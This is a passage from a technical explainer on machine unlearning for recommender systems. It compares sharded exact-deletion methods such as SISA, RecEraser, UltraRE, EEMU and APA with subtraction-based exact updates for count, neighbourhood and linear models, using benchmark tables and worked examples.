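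Other systems restart only in part. *GenRec* (2026) describes another Netflix ranker, which is trained in two phases. Netflix first trains a general language model on its own data about users and content, then trains that model further for ranking. It updates the first phase relatively rarely. Repeating only the second phase without Ana's data would leave whatever the model learned from her in the first. The YouTube system resets some small components at the start of every run, but they sit on shared layers that start from their previous weights. In both cases, the wait for a model free of a deleted user's data depends on the part that restarts least often.

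Continuous training makes very recent data easier to remove. Google's system saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, for example every hour. To remove a click from yesterday, the operator could go back to a checkpoint saved before it and train again on everything since then except that click. If the model trains on events in order of time, the result is the same as retraining from scratch, because the checkpoint contains no trace of the click. This is little help to someone who has used the service for five years and wants all of their data forgotten, since the last checkpoint without their data would be five years old.

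### Can people wait for the next run?

If an operator trains a new model every week from cleaned data, there is a strong case that this is enough. The result is exact, so the operator doesn't have to test the model for residual influence. Each run starts from scratch, so small errors can't build up over successive corrections. Few deletions are likely between runs, and Lubitzsch and colleagues expect a real service to retrain long before deletions reach the share of the data that benchmarks remove.

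ERASE still proposes unlearning between retraining runs because some requests are urgent. Its main example is a customer with an alcohol addiction. That customer would wait an average of 4.5 days for a model that no longer reflects the old purchases if retraining were weekly, and 16 days if it happened every 30 days. ERASE therefore treats each customer's sensitive purchases as a separate request to carry out quickly.

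The shop can deal with the most obvious part of this harm within seconds by filtering alcohol out of the customer's recommendations. The filter would miss the cocktail glasses and tonic water that the model recommends because it still represents the customer as a drinker. Unlearning could help with those if it worked well enough. Waiting a few more days seems less serious for someone who just wants to leave the service, since the model may already have held the same information for years.

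Spam affects everyone who uses the service, because fake clicks can push a product up their lists until the operator removes the clicks' influence. Since there is no legal deadline, the operator can collect many spam accounts and remove them together, as ERASE does in batches of 256. The operator can also block the promoted product in the meantime, although the fake clicks may have distorted the ranking of other items too. Retraining from scratch every week limits that damage to about eight days. Without scheduled retraining from scratch, there is no such limit, and the case for a faster method is much stronger.

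## Can splitting the training data make exact deletion cheap?

Retraining a model from scratch to remove a single click repeats all the work of training. If an operator instead trains ten separate models, each on a different tenth of the data, Ana's click affects only one of them, so only that one needs retraining. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues developed this idea into a general method in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The sharded methods for recommenders build on SISA.

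### SISA step by step

1. The operator divides the training data at random into shards, so that every record is in exactly one.
2. It trains one submodel on each shard. The submodels exchange no parameters or gradients during training.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices. It trains on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, trains on the first two slices together and saves another, and so on.
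4. To make a prediction, it runs every submodel and combines the answers by majority vote or by averaging.
5. To delete a record, it loads the checkpoint saved just before the record's slice came in and repeats the rest of that shard's training without the record.

The result is exact because the isolation in step 2 kept Ana's click out of the training of the other submodels and of the checkpoint from which retraining starts. A warm start doesn't have this guarantee, because it begins from parameters that were trained on the click. The guarantee assumes that people's requests do not depend on models the operator released earlier.

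Slicing reduces retraining much less than sharding does. If a shard is split into R slices and its total training time stays the same as without slicing, an average deletion requires repeating 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training. That is 70% for ten slices, and it stays above two thirds however many slices are used. The reduction is limited because nearly every deletion forces the operator to repeat the later stages of training, which use the most data.

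Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classification, not recommendation. On 250,000 shopping records, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled eight deletions 4.63 times faster than retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster than retraining, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute such losses to shards with too few examples of each class. Recommendation data have a similar shortage. Gowalla has about 25 interactions per item, so each of ten shards would have two or three per item.

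### How the saving disappears

Suppose an operator has K equal shards and collects r deletions before acting on them. Each deletion is equally likely to fall in any shard, independently of the others. A given deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/K, so all r miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^r. The shard needs retraining in every other case. Adding up over the K shards gives the expected number to retrain:

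K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^r)

| Deletions collected | 10 shards | 50 shards | 100 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 31.8 | 39.5 |
| 250 | 10.0 | 49.7 | 91.9 |

Bourtoule and colleagues derive the same expression in terms of data points and find that the gain from sharding disappears once requests exceed three times the number of shards. At that point, about 95% of the shards need retraining according to the formula.

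The bottom row corresponds to the illustrative 250 account deletions a week at a shop the size of Bol, if each account lies in one shard. With ten shards, a weekly batch would mean retraining everything, and daily batches of about 36 would still reach 9.8 shards on average. The operator could instead retrain one shard as each request arrives, but 250 requests a week would then take as much computation as 25 full retrainings. That is less than fully retraining for every request, but more than a single weekly run. The advantage over the weekly run is speed. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, a run that takes a day on all the data takes about two and a half hours on one shard.

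Keeping the shards equal in size also matters, because a larger shard takes longer to retrain and is more likely to contain the deleted record. If one of ten shards held half the data and the other nine shared the rest equally, an average deletion would take 28% as long as a full retraining, compared with 10% for equal shards.

An operator that can predict who will ask for deletion can do better than the formula by putting those people's data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a service in three countries with different deletion rates. Grouping people by how likely they were to ask reduced retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that people whom a model treats unfairly may be more likely to withdraw their data, so grouping them could make the predictions even less fair.

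### Why random shards suit recommenders badly

In the earlier example, training on Ana's data moved the western up Ben's list because both of them had clicked on the thriller. That link depends on Ben's click on the thriller and Ana's clicks on the thriller and the western. A submodel can learn the link only if all three clicks are in its shard. If the operator assigns interactions to ten shards at random, the probability of this is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%. If the operator keeps each user's interactions together and assigns whole users at random, the probability is 10%. Grouping similar users in the same shard raises it further.

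Chen and colleagues used this reasoning to design RecEraser, the method behind their 2022 paper. It starts by training a simple recommendation model on all the data to get an embedding for every user and item. To split the data by user, it then does the following:

1. It picks K users at random as the centres of the shards.
2. It measures the distance from every user's embedding to every centre and sorts all these distances, shortest first.
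3. It goes down the list and puts each user who does not yet have a shard into that centre's shard, unless the shard is full.
4. It moves each centre to the average of its users and repeats the procedure until the centres stop moving.

The size limit keeps the shards balanced but sends some users to a shard other than their nearest. RecEraser can also split the data by item in the same way, or by individual interaction. The distance between two interactions is the distance between their users multiplied by the distance between their items.

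Grouping makes the last step of SISA harder. If all of Ana's data are in one shard, nine of the ten submodels have learned nothing about her, and a plain average would bury the useful prediction under nine poor ones. RecEraser therefore uses attention, which computes the weight of each submodel separately for every user and item. Two submodels can represent the same tastes with quite different numbers, so RecEraser first learns a linear map that brings each submodel's embeddings into a common space. If pᵢ is Ana's mapped embedding from submodel i, the weight of that submodel is

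αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), where aᵢ = h·ReLU(Wpᵢ + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W, b and h. Ana's final embedding is the sum of the αᵢpᵢ. Items get their own weights in the same way. Fitting the weights takes about ten passes through the whole training set, while the submodels stay fixed.

Chen and colleagues compared RecEraser with full retraining and with SISA's random shards on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and on two MovieLens collections of film ratings. All the sharded methods used ten shards. The table shows recall@20 and the average time to delete one interaction for matrix factorisation trained with BPR and for LightGCN.

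| Data and model | Recall, retrained | Recall, random shards | Recall, RecEraser | Minutes, retraining | Minutes, RecEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, BPR | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.044 | 400 | 52 |
| Yelp, LightGCN | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 1,090 | 86 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.239 | 0.174 | 0.225 | 330 | 22 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 0.243 | 0.174 | 0.227 | 545 | 31 |
| MovieLens-10M, BPR | 0.302 | 0.251 | 0.281 | 3,250 | 320 |
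| MovieLens-10M, LightGCN | 0.306 | 0.203 | 0.290 | 25,330 | 940 |

Splitting the training data into random shards lowers recall by 17% to 48%, and RecEraser reduces the loss to between 5% and 16%. The loss is largest on Yelp, where the data are sparsest. The average Yelp user has about 35 training interactions, so a random split leaves three or four per shard.

By the developers' own timings, deletion was 8 to 27 times faster than retraining. Some of these speedups exceed ten, the number of shards, perhaps because training stopped once the validation score levelled off and the smaller submodels reached that point in fewer passes. Every deletion also requires refitting the attention weights on all the retained data, so adding shards would not shorten this step. For BPR on Yelp, refitting took 13 of the 52 minutes, which limits the speedup there to about 31 times, however many shards are used.

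### What UltraRE changes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UltraRE*, kept RecEraser's structure but replaced the clustering and the attention weights. RecEraser fills the shards greedily, so users who come late in the sorted list may end up far from their nearest centre. UltraRE treats the assignment as a transport problem, like shipping goods from many factories to a few warehouses of equal capacity. It gives every user i and centre j a weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and minimises

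Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ is the user's embedding and μⱼ the centre. Each of the N users' weights must add up to 1/N, and each of the K shards' weights to 1/K, so balance is part of the problem from the start. An extra term that favours spread-out weights makes a fast approximate solution possible. Each user then goes to the shard with the largest weight. For MovieLens-10M and 50 shards, this clustering took about four minutes, compared with more than 14 hours for RecEraser's.

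UltraRE combines the submodels with logistic regression, which is much simpler than an attention network. Logistic regression gave recommendations of about the same quality and took 12% less time to fit on average. Plain averaging did worse than the learned weights, by 3.5% for one model and 6.5% for LightGCN.

Li and colleagues tested a ten-shard split on two MovieLens collections and on Amazon reviews of digital music. The following results are for LightGCN after they deleted a random 5% of users.

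| Data | NDCG@10, retrained | Random shards | RecEraser | UltraRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.398 | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.440 | 0.391 | 0.414 | 0.419 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.459 | 0.396 | 0.425 | 0.431 |

UltraRE loses 3% to 6% compared with retraining, a small but consistent improvement of about one percentage point over RecEraser. The improvement is harder to explain because, in the same paper's measurements, RecEraser's clusters were less compact than random groups. Yet Chen and colleagues had found that clustered shards gave much better recommendations than random ones, so compactness may be a poor guide to how well a shard preserves the links between users.

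On MovieLens-1M, retraining LightGCN took 11,372 seconds. UltraRE took 1,219 seconds to train its ten submodels in parallel and another 624 to fit the combiner. Li and colleagues leave the combiner unchanged after a deletion, so they count only the submodel time, which makes deletion 9.3 times faster than retraining. Refitting the combiner reduces the speedup to 6.2 times. Deleting five per cent of users removes about 300 people, who are almost certainly spread across all ten shards, so the operator gets the result sooner but trains on nearly as much data as in a full retraining. *Obliviate* (2026) notes that methods of this kind preserve recommendation quality well but still need substantial retraining for each request.

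### Splitting by user or by item

How many shards a request affects depends on how the operator split the data. Splitting by user puts all of Ana's interactions in one shard, so closing her account means retraining one submodel. Splitting by item may put the thriller in one shard and the western in another.

The formula for expected shards gives a rough estimate of how many shards Ana's deletion would affect if r is the number of her interactions. Twenty interactions scattered at random over ten shards are expected to reach 8.8 of them, and 177, the average at Bol, to reach all ten. Clustering helps somewhat, because someone who watches only westerns will have most of them in the same shard, but many people have broader tastes. Splitting by item works better for withdrawn items, because removing a film affects only one shard, whereas with a split by user it affects every shard with someone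 who watched the film.

Chen and colleagues generally got the best recommendations by splitting the data by interaction, which does not keep each user's or each item's data in one part. They timed deletions by removing 100 random interactions one at a time, so their speed-ups apply to someone who removes a single film from their history, not to someone who closes an account. An operator that mostly receives account deletions should split by user, even if that makes the recommendations slightly worse.

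*Making Recommender Systems Forget* (2022) presents LASER, which also groups similar data but trains a single model on one group after another. This preserves recommendation quality much better than training separate submodels. But Li and colleagues put its speed-up at no more than twofold, because deleting data halfway through the sequence still requires repeating the second half of the training.

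### Is a learned partition still exact?

RecEraser and UltraRE use all the data in two steps outside the submodels, computing the embeddings for the clustering and fitting the combiner. Alshabanah, Balasubramanian and Annavaram (2025) argue in *Meta-Learn to Unlearn* that neither method is exact unless the operator repeats both steps after every deletion.

Their argument follows from the definition of exact unlearning. Suppose Ana's click moved Ben's embedding just far enough to put him in shard 3 instead of shard 4. The operator deletes the click and retrains Ana's submodel, but Ben stays in shard 3, whereas retraining from scratch would have put him in shard 4. The submodels therefore still depend on Ana's click, even though none of them has it in its training data.

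The old partition was built using Ana's data, so a model retrained on it is still influenced by that data. An operator could treat the partition as part of the training procedure and compare the corrected model with this retrained one. The two would match, but the match wouldn't show that Ana's influence had been removed.

The combiner raises the same problem. Bourtoule and colleagues had already advised against combining submodels in a way that involves the training data. They rejected a learned combiner because its small gain in accuracy was not worth the extra retraining. After a deletion, RecEraser refits its combiner but keeps the old partition, while UltraRE, as Li and colleagues timed it, keeps both the old combiner and the old partition. By the strict definition, both methods are approximate, and neither has a proved limit on the remaining influence of the deleted data.

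That influence is probably very small. It would be hard to work out Ana's click from which shard Ben is in, but Alshabanah and colleagues do not measure how much a fixed partition reveals. The flaw matters most to an operator that trusts the label "exact" and so does not test for residual influence.

Repairing it would take a lot of computation. *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) points out that RecEraser uses the full data set to train both its preliminary model and its combiner. The operator would have to repeat both, redo the clustering, and retrain every submodel whose shard had gained or lost a user. UltraRE's faster clustering shortens only the clustering step.

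The simpler remedy is to assign users to shards at random, independently of their behaviour, and average the submodels' scores. Deleting Ana then leaves the same distribution of partitions as a fresh random assignment of everyone else. This holds exactly when the operator draws each user's shard independently. If the operator forces the shards to be equal in size, the distributions differ, because a long run of deletions leaves the shards uneven and a fresh partition would even them out. Random shards also reduce recommendation quality, which is the problem that led to RecEraser.

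### Recovering quality with meta-learning

Alshabanah and colleagues try to keep random shards and plain averaging without that loss. Their method, EEMU (enhanced exact machine unlearning), uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to a new task from a few examples. Each task here is recommending items to one user.

Within each shard, EEMU divides a user's interactions into a support set and a smaller query set. With θ for the submodel's parameters, L for its error, and α and β for step sizes, training repeats two steps:

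- For each user u in a batch, it computes temporary parameters θᵤ = θ − α∇L(θ) from the support set.
- It then changes θ to θ − β∇L(θᵤ), using the query sets of all users in the batch.

The second step measures the error after the temporary adjustment, so it favours parameters that work well for a user after a small change, even if they are not the best starting point for everyone on average.

When Ana asks for recommendations, EEMU draws a few of her interactions from all the shards, favoring unpopular items because they reveal more about her taste. It adjusts a temporary copy of each submodel to these interactions, averages the copies' scores and discards the copies. This lets data from other shards improve her recommendations without changing any stored submodel. If she deletes a click, EEMU can no longer draw it, and the operator retrains the one submodel that was trained on it.

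The experiments used eight shards and four data sets. They measured the hit rate, the share of users whose one hidden item appears among the top ten recommendations.

| Data | Retrained | Random shards, averaged | Random shards, RecEraser's combiner | EEMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| BookCrossing | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Gowalla | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.057 |
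| Epinions | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

EEMU outperforms every other sharded method in the study, and on two data sets it also outperforms full retraining. The retrained model had neither shards nor meta-learning, so those two results don't show that splitting the data is harmless. A single model trained with meta-learning on all the data might do better than either, and only a comparison with that model would isolate the effect of sharding. The RecEraser column only partly tests RecEraser, because it includes the learned combiner but not the clustered shards.

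Alshabanah and colleagues measure the computation needed for deletion in arithmetic operations per pass through the data, instead of time. On MovieLens-1M, one pass takes 3,379 billion operations for full retraining and 432 billion for one of EEMU's eight shards. It takes almost the same number with plain averaging as with EEMU, and 912 billion with RecEraser's combiner. These figures do not account for how many passes each method needs.

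They also apply to the deletion of single interactions. EEMU scatters each user's interactions at random, and an average MovieLens-1M user has more than 160, so closing one account means retraining all eight submodels. The paper tests removing 5% and 10% of users and finds that recommendation quality drops little, but it does not report how much computation those deletions required.

EEMU also moves some work from training to serving, since every user needs temporary copies of all the submodels. A large service may process more than 64,000 users in one batch, and separate copies for each would take far too much memory. Alshabanah and colleagues therefore let similar users share copies, and quality remained fairly stable with as few as 25 groups. If the operator kept these shared copies between visits, it would have to rebuild them after a deletion, because one user's clicks would have helped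 adjust the copy that others use.

### Sharded adapters for language models

Some newer recommenders build on a large language model. *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a type in which the operator turns each training example into text. The text lists titles that a user liked and disliked and asks whether the user will like another title, and the model learns to answer yes or no. Training a complete language model for each shard would take too much computation to be practical.

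Operators usually freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices, BA, to a large matrix W₀ in the model. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side of B and A is 8, the adapter has about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Everything the system learned from users' clicks is in the adapter, provided that the operator did not also train the underlying model on them. Netflix's GenRec, with its two training phases, would not meet this condition.

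Hu and colleagues' method, Adapter Partition and Aggregation (APA), trains one adapter per shard. It groups training examples by the meaning of their text, as represented by the untuned language model. Running the language model once per adapter would multiply the computation needed for every recommendation, so APA merges the adapters into one and runs the model once. For each new recommendation request, it finds the most similar examples in a held-out validation set and gives more weight in the merge to the adapters that made the smallest errors on them.

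The test used only 1,024 training examples in four shards, from a book data set and a film data set. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the model scores a liked item above a disliked one. For books, APA reached 0.683, compared with 0.674 for full retraining and 0.673 for random shards with averaged predictions. For films, it reached 0.726, compared with 0.743 for full retraining and 0.704 for random shards. Deleting an example from the film data took 10,335 seconds, 3.96 times faster than retraining and close to the maximum for four shards. Five independent deletions would affect three of the four shards. Smaller shards made deletion faster, but quality dropped markedly once a shard had only 128 examples.

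The objection to RecEraser applies only partly to APA, because the language model that groups the examples was not trained on anyone's clicks and the weights need no training. But the centres of the groups still depend on all the examples, including those that users later delete. The validation examples also come from users, so the operator has to delete them on request, which is easy because it changes the weights without any retraining.

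*DP2Unlearning* (2025) lists poor generalisation, limited scalability and high memory use as APA's weaknesses. One possible improvement comes from work on language models in general. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) builds on SISA's slices, where a deletion from an early slice makes all the later checkpoints unusable. Its method trains several copies of each submodel with the slices in different orders, so the affected slice is more likely to have come late in at least one copy. The operator can then switch off the layers that learned from that slice and keep the model running without immediate retraining. However, the extra copies require more training and storage.

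Two methods from 2026 for language-model recommenders edit the trained model instead of retraining shards. *CURE* (2026) updates different components of the model differently, because uniform updates make forgetting conflict with keeping good recommendations. *U-CAN* (2026) weakens, in a single pass, the parts of an adapter that respond most to the forget set and contribute least to other recommendations. Both are approximate, so an operator that chooses them for their speed gives up the guarantee of exact deletion that retraining a shard provides.

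## Which recommendation models can be corrected exactly without retraining?

Some recommendation models consist only of counts and sums. To remove a click from such a model, the operator subtracts what the click added. The result has the same numbers as a model built without the click, and no shards or retraining are needed.

### Subtracting from counts

Many shops recommend items that the same people tend to buy. A simple model of this kind stores how many users interacted with each item and how many interacted with each pair of items. *Amnesia* (Schelter, 2020) showed how to remove a user from it. The operator subtracts one from the count of every item and every pair of items in the user's history, then recalculates the similarities that depend on these counts.

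Suppose four people bought item A, four bought item B, and three of them bought both. Cosine similarity divides the number of shared buyers by the square root of the product of the two buyer counts. Jaccard similarity, which Schelter used, divides the same number by the number of people who bought at least one of the items. One shared buyer now asks the shop to forget their purchase of B.

| | Before | After |
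|---|---|---|
| Buyers of A | 4 | 4 |
| Buyers of B | 4 | 3 |
| Buyers of both | 3 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity | 3/√16 = 0.75 | 2/√12 = 0.58 |
| Jaccard similarity | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

Building the model involves no random starting values, so rebuilding it from the remaining purchases would give exactly these similarities. This is a closer match than the definition of exact unlearning demands, which is only that the corrected and rebuilt models have the same probability distribution.

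A user with twice as many items has about four times as many item pairs, so long histories take longer to remove. In Schelter's tests, removing a user was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than retraining on joke and DVD ratings, and about 100 times faster on MovieLens-1M, where histories are longer. However, storing the counts alongside the similarities roughly doubles the model's size in memory.

Schelter also showed why deleting the records alone is not enough. One user of a book site had read four novels about teenage suicide. If the site deleted that history but kept its old table of similarities between users, the table would still show which users were most similar to this person. Three of those users had similarities of 0.20 to 0.25, compared with an average of about 0.04, and their histories contained three of the four novels. Anyone could then guess what the deleted history contained.

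Subtraction works here because each click affects only a few of the stored numbers. A neural model doesn't store a sum from which one click's contribution can be subtracted, so approximate methods estimate that contribution.

### Keeping lists of neighbours up to date

Other models recommend what similar users bought. To respond quickly, they store a list of each user's k most similar users, and a single deletion can change many of these lists. In the earlier example, Ana clicked on the thriller and the western, and Ben only on the thriller, so their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If Ana deletes her click on the western, their similarity rises to 1, and she may enter Ben's list even though he never clicked on the western.

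Schelter, Ariannezhad and de Rijke (2023), in *Forget Me Now*, built an index called Caboose that handles such changes exactly. It deletes an interaction in four stages:

1. It removes the interaction from the stored data and updates the user's total.
2. It recalculates the user's similarity to everyone who had an item in common with them.
3. It goes through those people's lists and adds, moves or removes the user where it can.
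4. It rebuilds a list from the data if the user has dropped below the lowest place on it. Someone outside the list may now belong there, and the index does not store who was next in line.

The last stage is the slowest, but it was rarely necessary in the experiments. On music data with a million users and 257 million interactions, half of the deletions took no more than 317 milliseconds and 90% took no more than 550. On four smaller data sets, the median was below 100 milliseconds. In most cases, deletion was about 10,000 times faster than rebuilding the index.

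These times are for one interaction. The average user in the music data has 257, so deleting an account one interaction at a time would take about 80 seconds. At the same speed, the illustrative 250 account deletions a week at Bol, which involve 44,000 interactions, would take about four hours of computing. Bol has 13 times as many users as the music data, so each deletion would probably take longer there. Even so, users would not have to wait for a weekly retraining run to have their data removed.

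Schelter and colleagues also tested whether deletion changes recommendations, using grocery data and three models that predict a customer's next basket. Among customers who had bought baby items, meat or alcohol, between 21.5% and 37.5% had products from that category in their top ten recommendations. Deleting those customers' purchases in the category from the models removed the products from the recommendations for at least 97.9% of them. Most of the failures involved alcohol, probably because people often buy it with certain foods that remained in the purchase history.

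### Deleting a basket

One of those three models, TIFU-kNN, describes each customer by an average of past baskets in which older baskets count for less. Wang and Schelter (2022), in *Efficiently Maintaining Next Basket Recommendations under Additions and Deletions*, worked out how to delete a basket from this average. If xᵢ is 1 when basket i contains wine and 0 otherwise, the customer's number for wine is

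x̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ rⁿ⁻ⁱxᵢ,

where n is the number of baskets and r is at most 1. With r = 0.9 and wine in the first and third of three baskets, the number is (0.81 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.60. Deleting the second basket, which had no wine in it, raises the number to (0.9 + 1)/2, or 0.95, because there is one basket fewer and the first is now a step closer to the present. The update therefore has to divide the contribution of all earlier baskets by r.

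Each repetition of that division magnifies rounding errors, so they grow exponentially with the number of deletions. In the researchers' test, the error reached 1% after 180 consecutive deletions from one customer. New purchases shrink the error, and the operator can remove it by recalculating the customer's average from the stored baskets.

Besides rounding, the way TIFU-kNN groups baskets is a second source of inexactness. The model averages baskets in groups of a fixed size and then averages the groups. If a customer deletes an early basket, every later basket should move up a place, which would change all the later groups. Wang and Schelter avoid recomputing those groups by letting the affected group shrink. The result is not quite the same as a rebuilt model's, and the short group still shows that a basket is missing. Recommendation quality barely changed in their tests, but only one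 customer in a thousand had deleted anything.

An update took about a millisecond in a test with one customer and one product, but that time covers only the customer's own average. *Snapcase* (Schelter, Grafberger and de Rijke, 2024) combines such averages with Caboose in a system that also updates the lists of neighbours. The system handles deletions in under a second on a dataset of 33.8 million purchases by 206,209 customers of Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Maintaining the lists is the hard part, because deleting one purchase means checking the lists of several thousand customers, and a popular product can connect someone to half of all users. Several online grocery platforms already use the underlying recommendation algorithm.

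### Linear models with a closed-form solution

The models so far use similarities that someone chose in advance. EASE, a model from Netflix that Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, introduced, learns its weights from the data and can still forget by subtraction. Its weight Bᵢⱼ is the amount that having item i in a user's history adds to the score of item j. Training looks for weights that predict each item in a user's history from the other items. With X for the table of interactions, it minimises

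‖X − XB‖² + λ‖B‖², with Bⱼⱼ = 0 for every item.

The number λ keeps the weights small, and the zeros stop the model from simply predicting each item from itself. This problem has a single solution, which a formula gives directly:

P = (G + λI)⁻¹ and Bᵢⱼ = −Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼⱼ for i ≠ j.

Here I is the identity matrix, and G = XᵀX contains the number of users for each item and each pair of items. These are the same counts as before, so deleting a user from G is again a subtraction. The slow step is computing the inverse P, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of items with the basic method.

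The operator can avoid repeating that step with the Sherman-Morrison formula from 1950. If x is the user's row of ones and zeros, removing the user changes P to

P + (Px)(Px)ᵀ / (1 − xᵀPx).

For items A and B again, with λ = 1, the matrix G + λI has 5 on its diagonal and 3 elsewhere, so P has 5/16 on its diagonal and −3/16 elsewhere, and both weights are 0.6. If one of the buyers of both items closes their account, then x = (1, 1), both entries of Px are 1/8, and xᵀPx is 1/4. The formula adds (1/64)/(3/4), or 1/48, to every entry of P, which gives 1/3 on the diagonal and −1/6 elsewhere. Both weights fall to 0.5, the same value that retraining on the four remaining buyers' data would give.

 

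To delete a single purchase, the operator applies the formula twice, first to remove the user's old history and then, with both signs flipped, to add back the history without that purchase. On a MovieLens collection with 20,108 films, each update changes about 400 million numbers, whereas recomputing the inverse by the basic method takes roughly 8 trillion operations. Steck's paper is about accuracy, not deletion, but Schelter timed a similar update for ridge regression, a related linear model. On data about 463,715 songs, the update was more than 1,000 times faster than retraining.

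Rounding errors can build up in P, but the counts in G are whole numbers and stay exact, so the operator can periodically recompute P from them. The result is exact for a fixed λ. If the operator chose λ by testing the model on data that included the deleted user's, that user could still have a very small influence on the model through λ.

### Matrix factorisation by alternating least squares

Matrix factorisation has no such formula, because user and item embeddings depend on each other. If the item embeddings are fixed, however, a formula gives the best embedding for each user, and the reverse is also true. Alternating least squares (ALS) switches between the two until the embeddings settle. It minimises

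Σ cᵤᵢ(tᵤᵢ − pᵤ·qᵢ)² + λ(Σ‖pᵤ‖² + Σ‖qᵢ‖²),

where tᵤᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 for an empty cell, and the confidence cᵤᵢ determines how much that cell counts.

Xu and colleagues adapted this procedure for deletion. Their method, Unlearn-ALS, sets both t and c to zero for every deleted click and then resumes ALS from the old embeddings. They call the method exact because they prove that it minimises the same quantity as retraining on the retain set.

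The proof does not show that the two procedures produce the same model. ALS can end in different solutions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these need not even be rotations of one another. Suppose retraining without Ana's click reaches each of two equally good solutions in half of all runs, but the original training, which included her click, reached the first in 90% of runs. Resuming from the old embeddings would probably keep most of those runs at the first solution. Each result is a model that retraining could have produced, which satisfies Cao and Yang's 2015 definition, but it is not exact under the later definition, which requires the probabilities to match. In practice, operators also stop training before either procedure reaches a minimum.

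The proof adds up errors over observed clicks only, but many ALS recommenders also give every empty cell a confidence of 1. Retraining such a model would treat Ana's deleted click as another empty cell, with a confidence of 1. Unlearn-ALS gives it a confidence of 0, so it would minimise a slightly different objective, and the lone zero would mark where the deleted click had been. Setting the confidence to 1 would fix both problems. The difference hardly mattered in the experiments, where empty cells had a confidence of zero or nearly zero.

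On MovieLens-1M, Unlearn-ALS typically converged within 10 passes through the data, although some runs took up to 45. Retraining took 40 to 70. Unlearn-ALS saves much less computation than subtraction does, because each pass still covers all users and items.

Xu and colleagues then used membership inference to look for remaining traces. Using only the model's predicted scores, the test could barely distinguish deleted clicks from retained ones. Its results for Unlearn-ALS and retraining were so close that noise dominated the difference. This is weak evidence of successful deletion, because the researchers removed clicks at random, and a good model predicts randomly missing clicks well whether or not it has seen them. In a refined version of the test, vulnerability fell as unlearning continued, but only on the smaller data set and for some deletion sizes. The researchers do not believe that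 the method is "absolutely private".

### Is matrix correction exact?

*Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* presents IMCorrect, a method for models that, like EASE, multiply a user's history by a table of item-to-item weights. IMCorrect first removes the deleted interactions from the user's history, which immediately changes that user's recommendations. It then scales down the weights towards each item by the share of that item's interactions that were deleted, and subtracts a fraction of the weights that a model would learn from the deleted data alone.

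The paper describes IMCorrect as approximate, and the two-item example confirms it. If someone who bought both items deletes only the purchase of B, retraining EASE gives a weight of 0.40 from A to B and 0.50 from B to A. IMCorrect gives 0.45 from A to B and leaves the weight from B to A at 0.60, because nobody deleted a purchase of A.

IMCorrect took 30 seconds on MovieLens-1M, compared with 13 minutes for retraining. In one test, 1,000 fake interactions raised a film's appearances in recommendation lists from 1 to 106, and IMCorrect reduced them to 0. This makes it useful against spam, where an approximate correction is enough. EASE can be updated exactly, so there is little reason to accept IMCorrect's error for that model.

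The paper also suggests that deleting the click from the user's history can protect privacy without changing the weights, because the weights describe items and not people. There is reason to doubt this, because Schelter showed that someone with an old table of item similarities can compare it with one computed from the remaining data, and the differences point to what a deleted user had chosen.

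### What does exactness cost in quality?

An operator that chooses one of these models to make deletion easier gives up any accuracy a neural recommender would have added. For groceries, there may be no loss. In the *Snapcase* paper, Schelter and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2023 in which neighbourhood methods predicted the next basket better than neural ones, largely because people buy the same things again. For films and music, Steck found EASE more accurate than several deep models on most of the data sets tested.

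Those comparisons predate many of today's recommenders, including those built on large language models. The 2026 benchmark ERASE, by Lubitzsch and colleagues, tests nine models on three kinds of recommendation, but it includes no neighbourhood models or linear models with a closed-form solution, so it can't show how these compare with newer recommenders. The systems that Netflix, YouTube and Pinterest have described recently are neural, which suggests that large services gain something from them. Part of the gain may come from information that a table of clicks leaves out, such as text, images and the time of day, so a shop that has only purchase records may not see the same benefit.

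A large catalogue can also rule a model out. EASE stores a weight for every pair of items. At four bytes per weight, this takes about 1.6 gigabytes for 20,108 films and would take about 77 terabytes for the 4.4 million books in one of the ERASE data sets. Neighbourhood models avoid this by storing a short list for each user.

Splitting the data into shards usually lowers recall, but a shop whose best model is already a neighbourhood model loses no recall by choosing exact deletion. Other operators can measure the loss before the first deletion request by training a simple model and a neural one on their own data and comparing the two models' recommendations.

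## How do approximate methods remove the influence of an interaction?

Most approximate methods for recommenders build on the same estimate. They use the slope and curvature of the training loss to predict the parameters the model would have learned without the deleted interaction.

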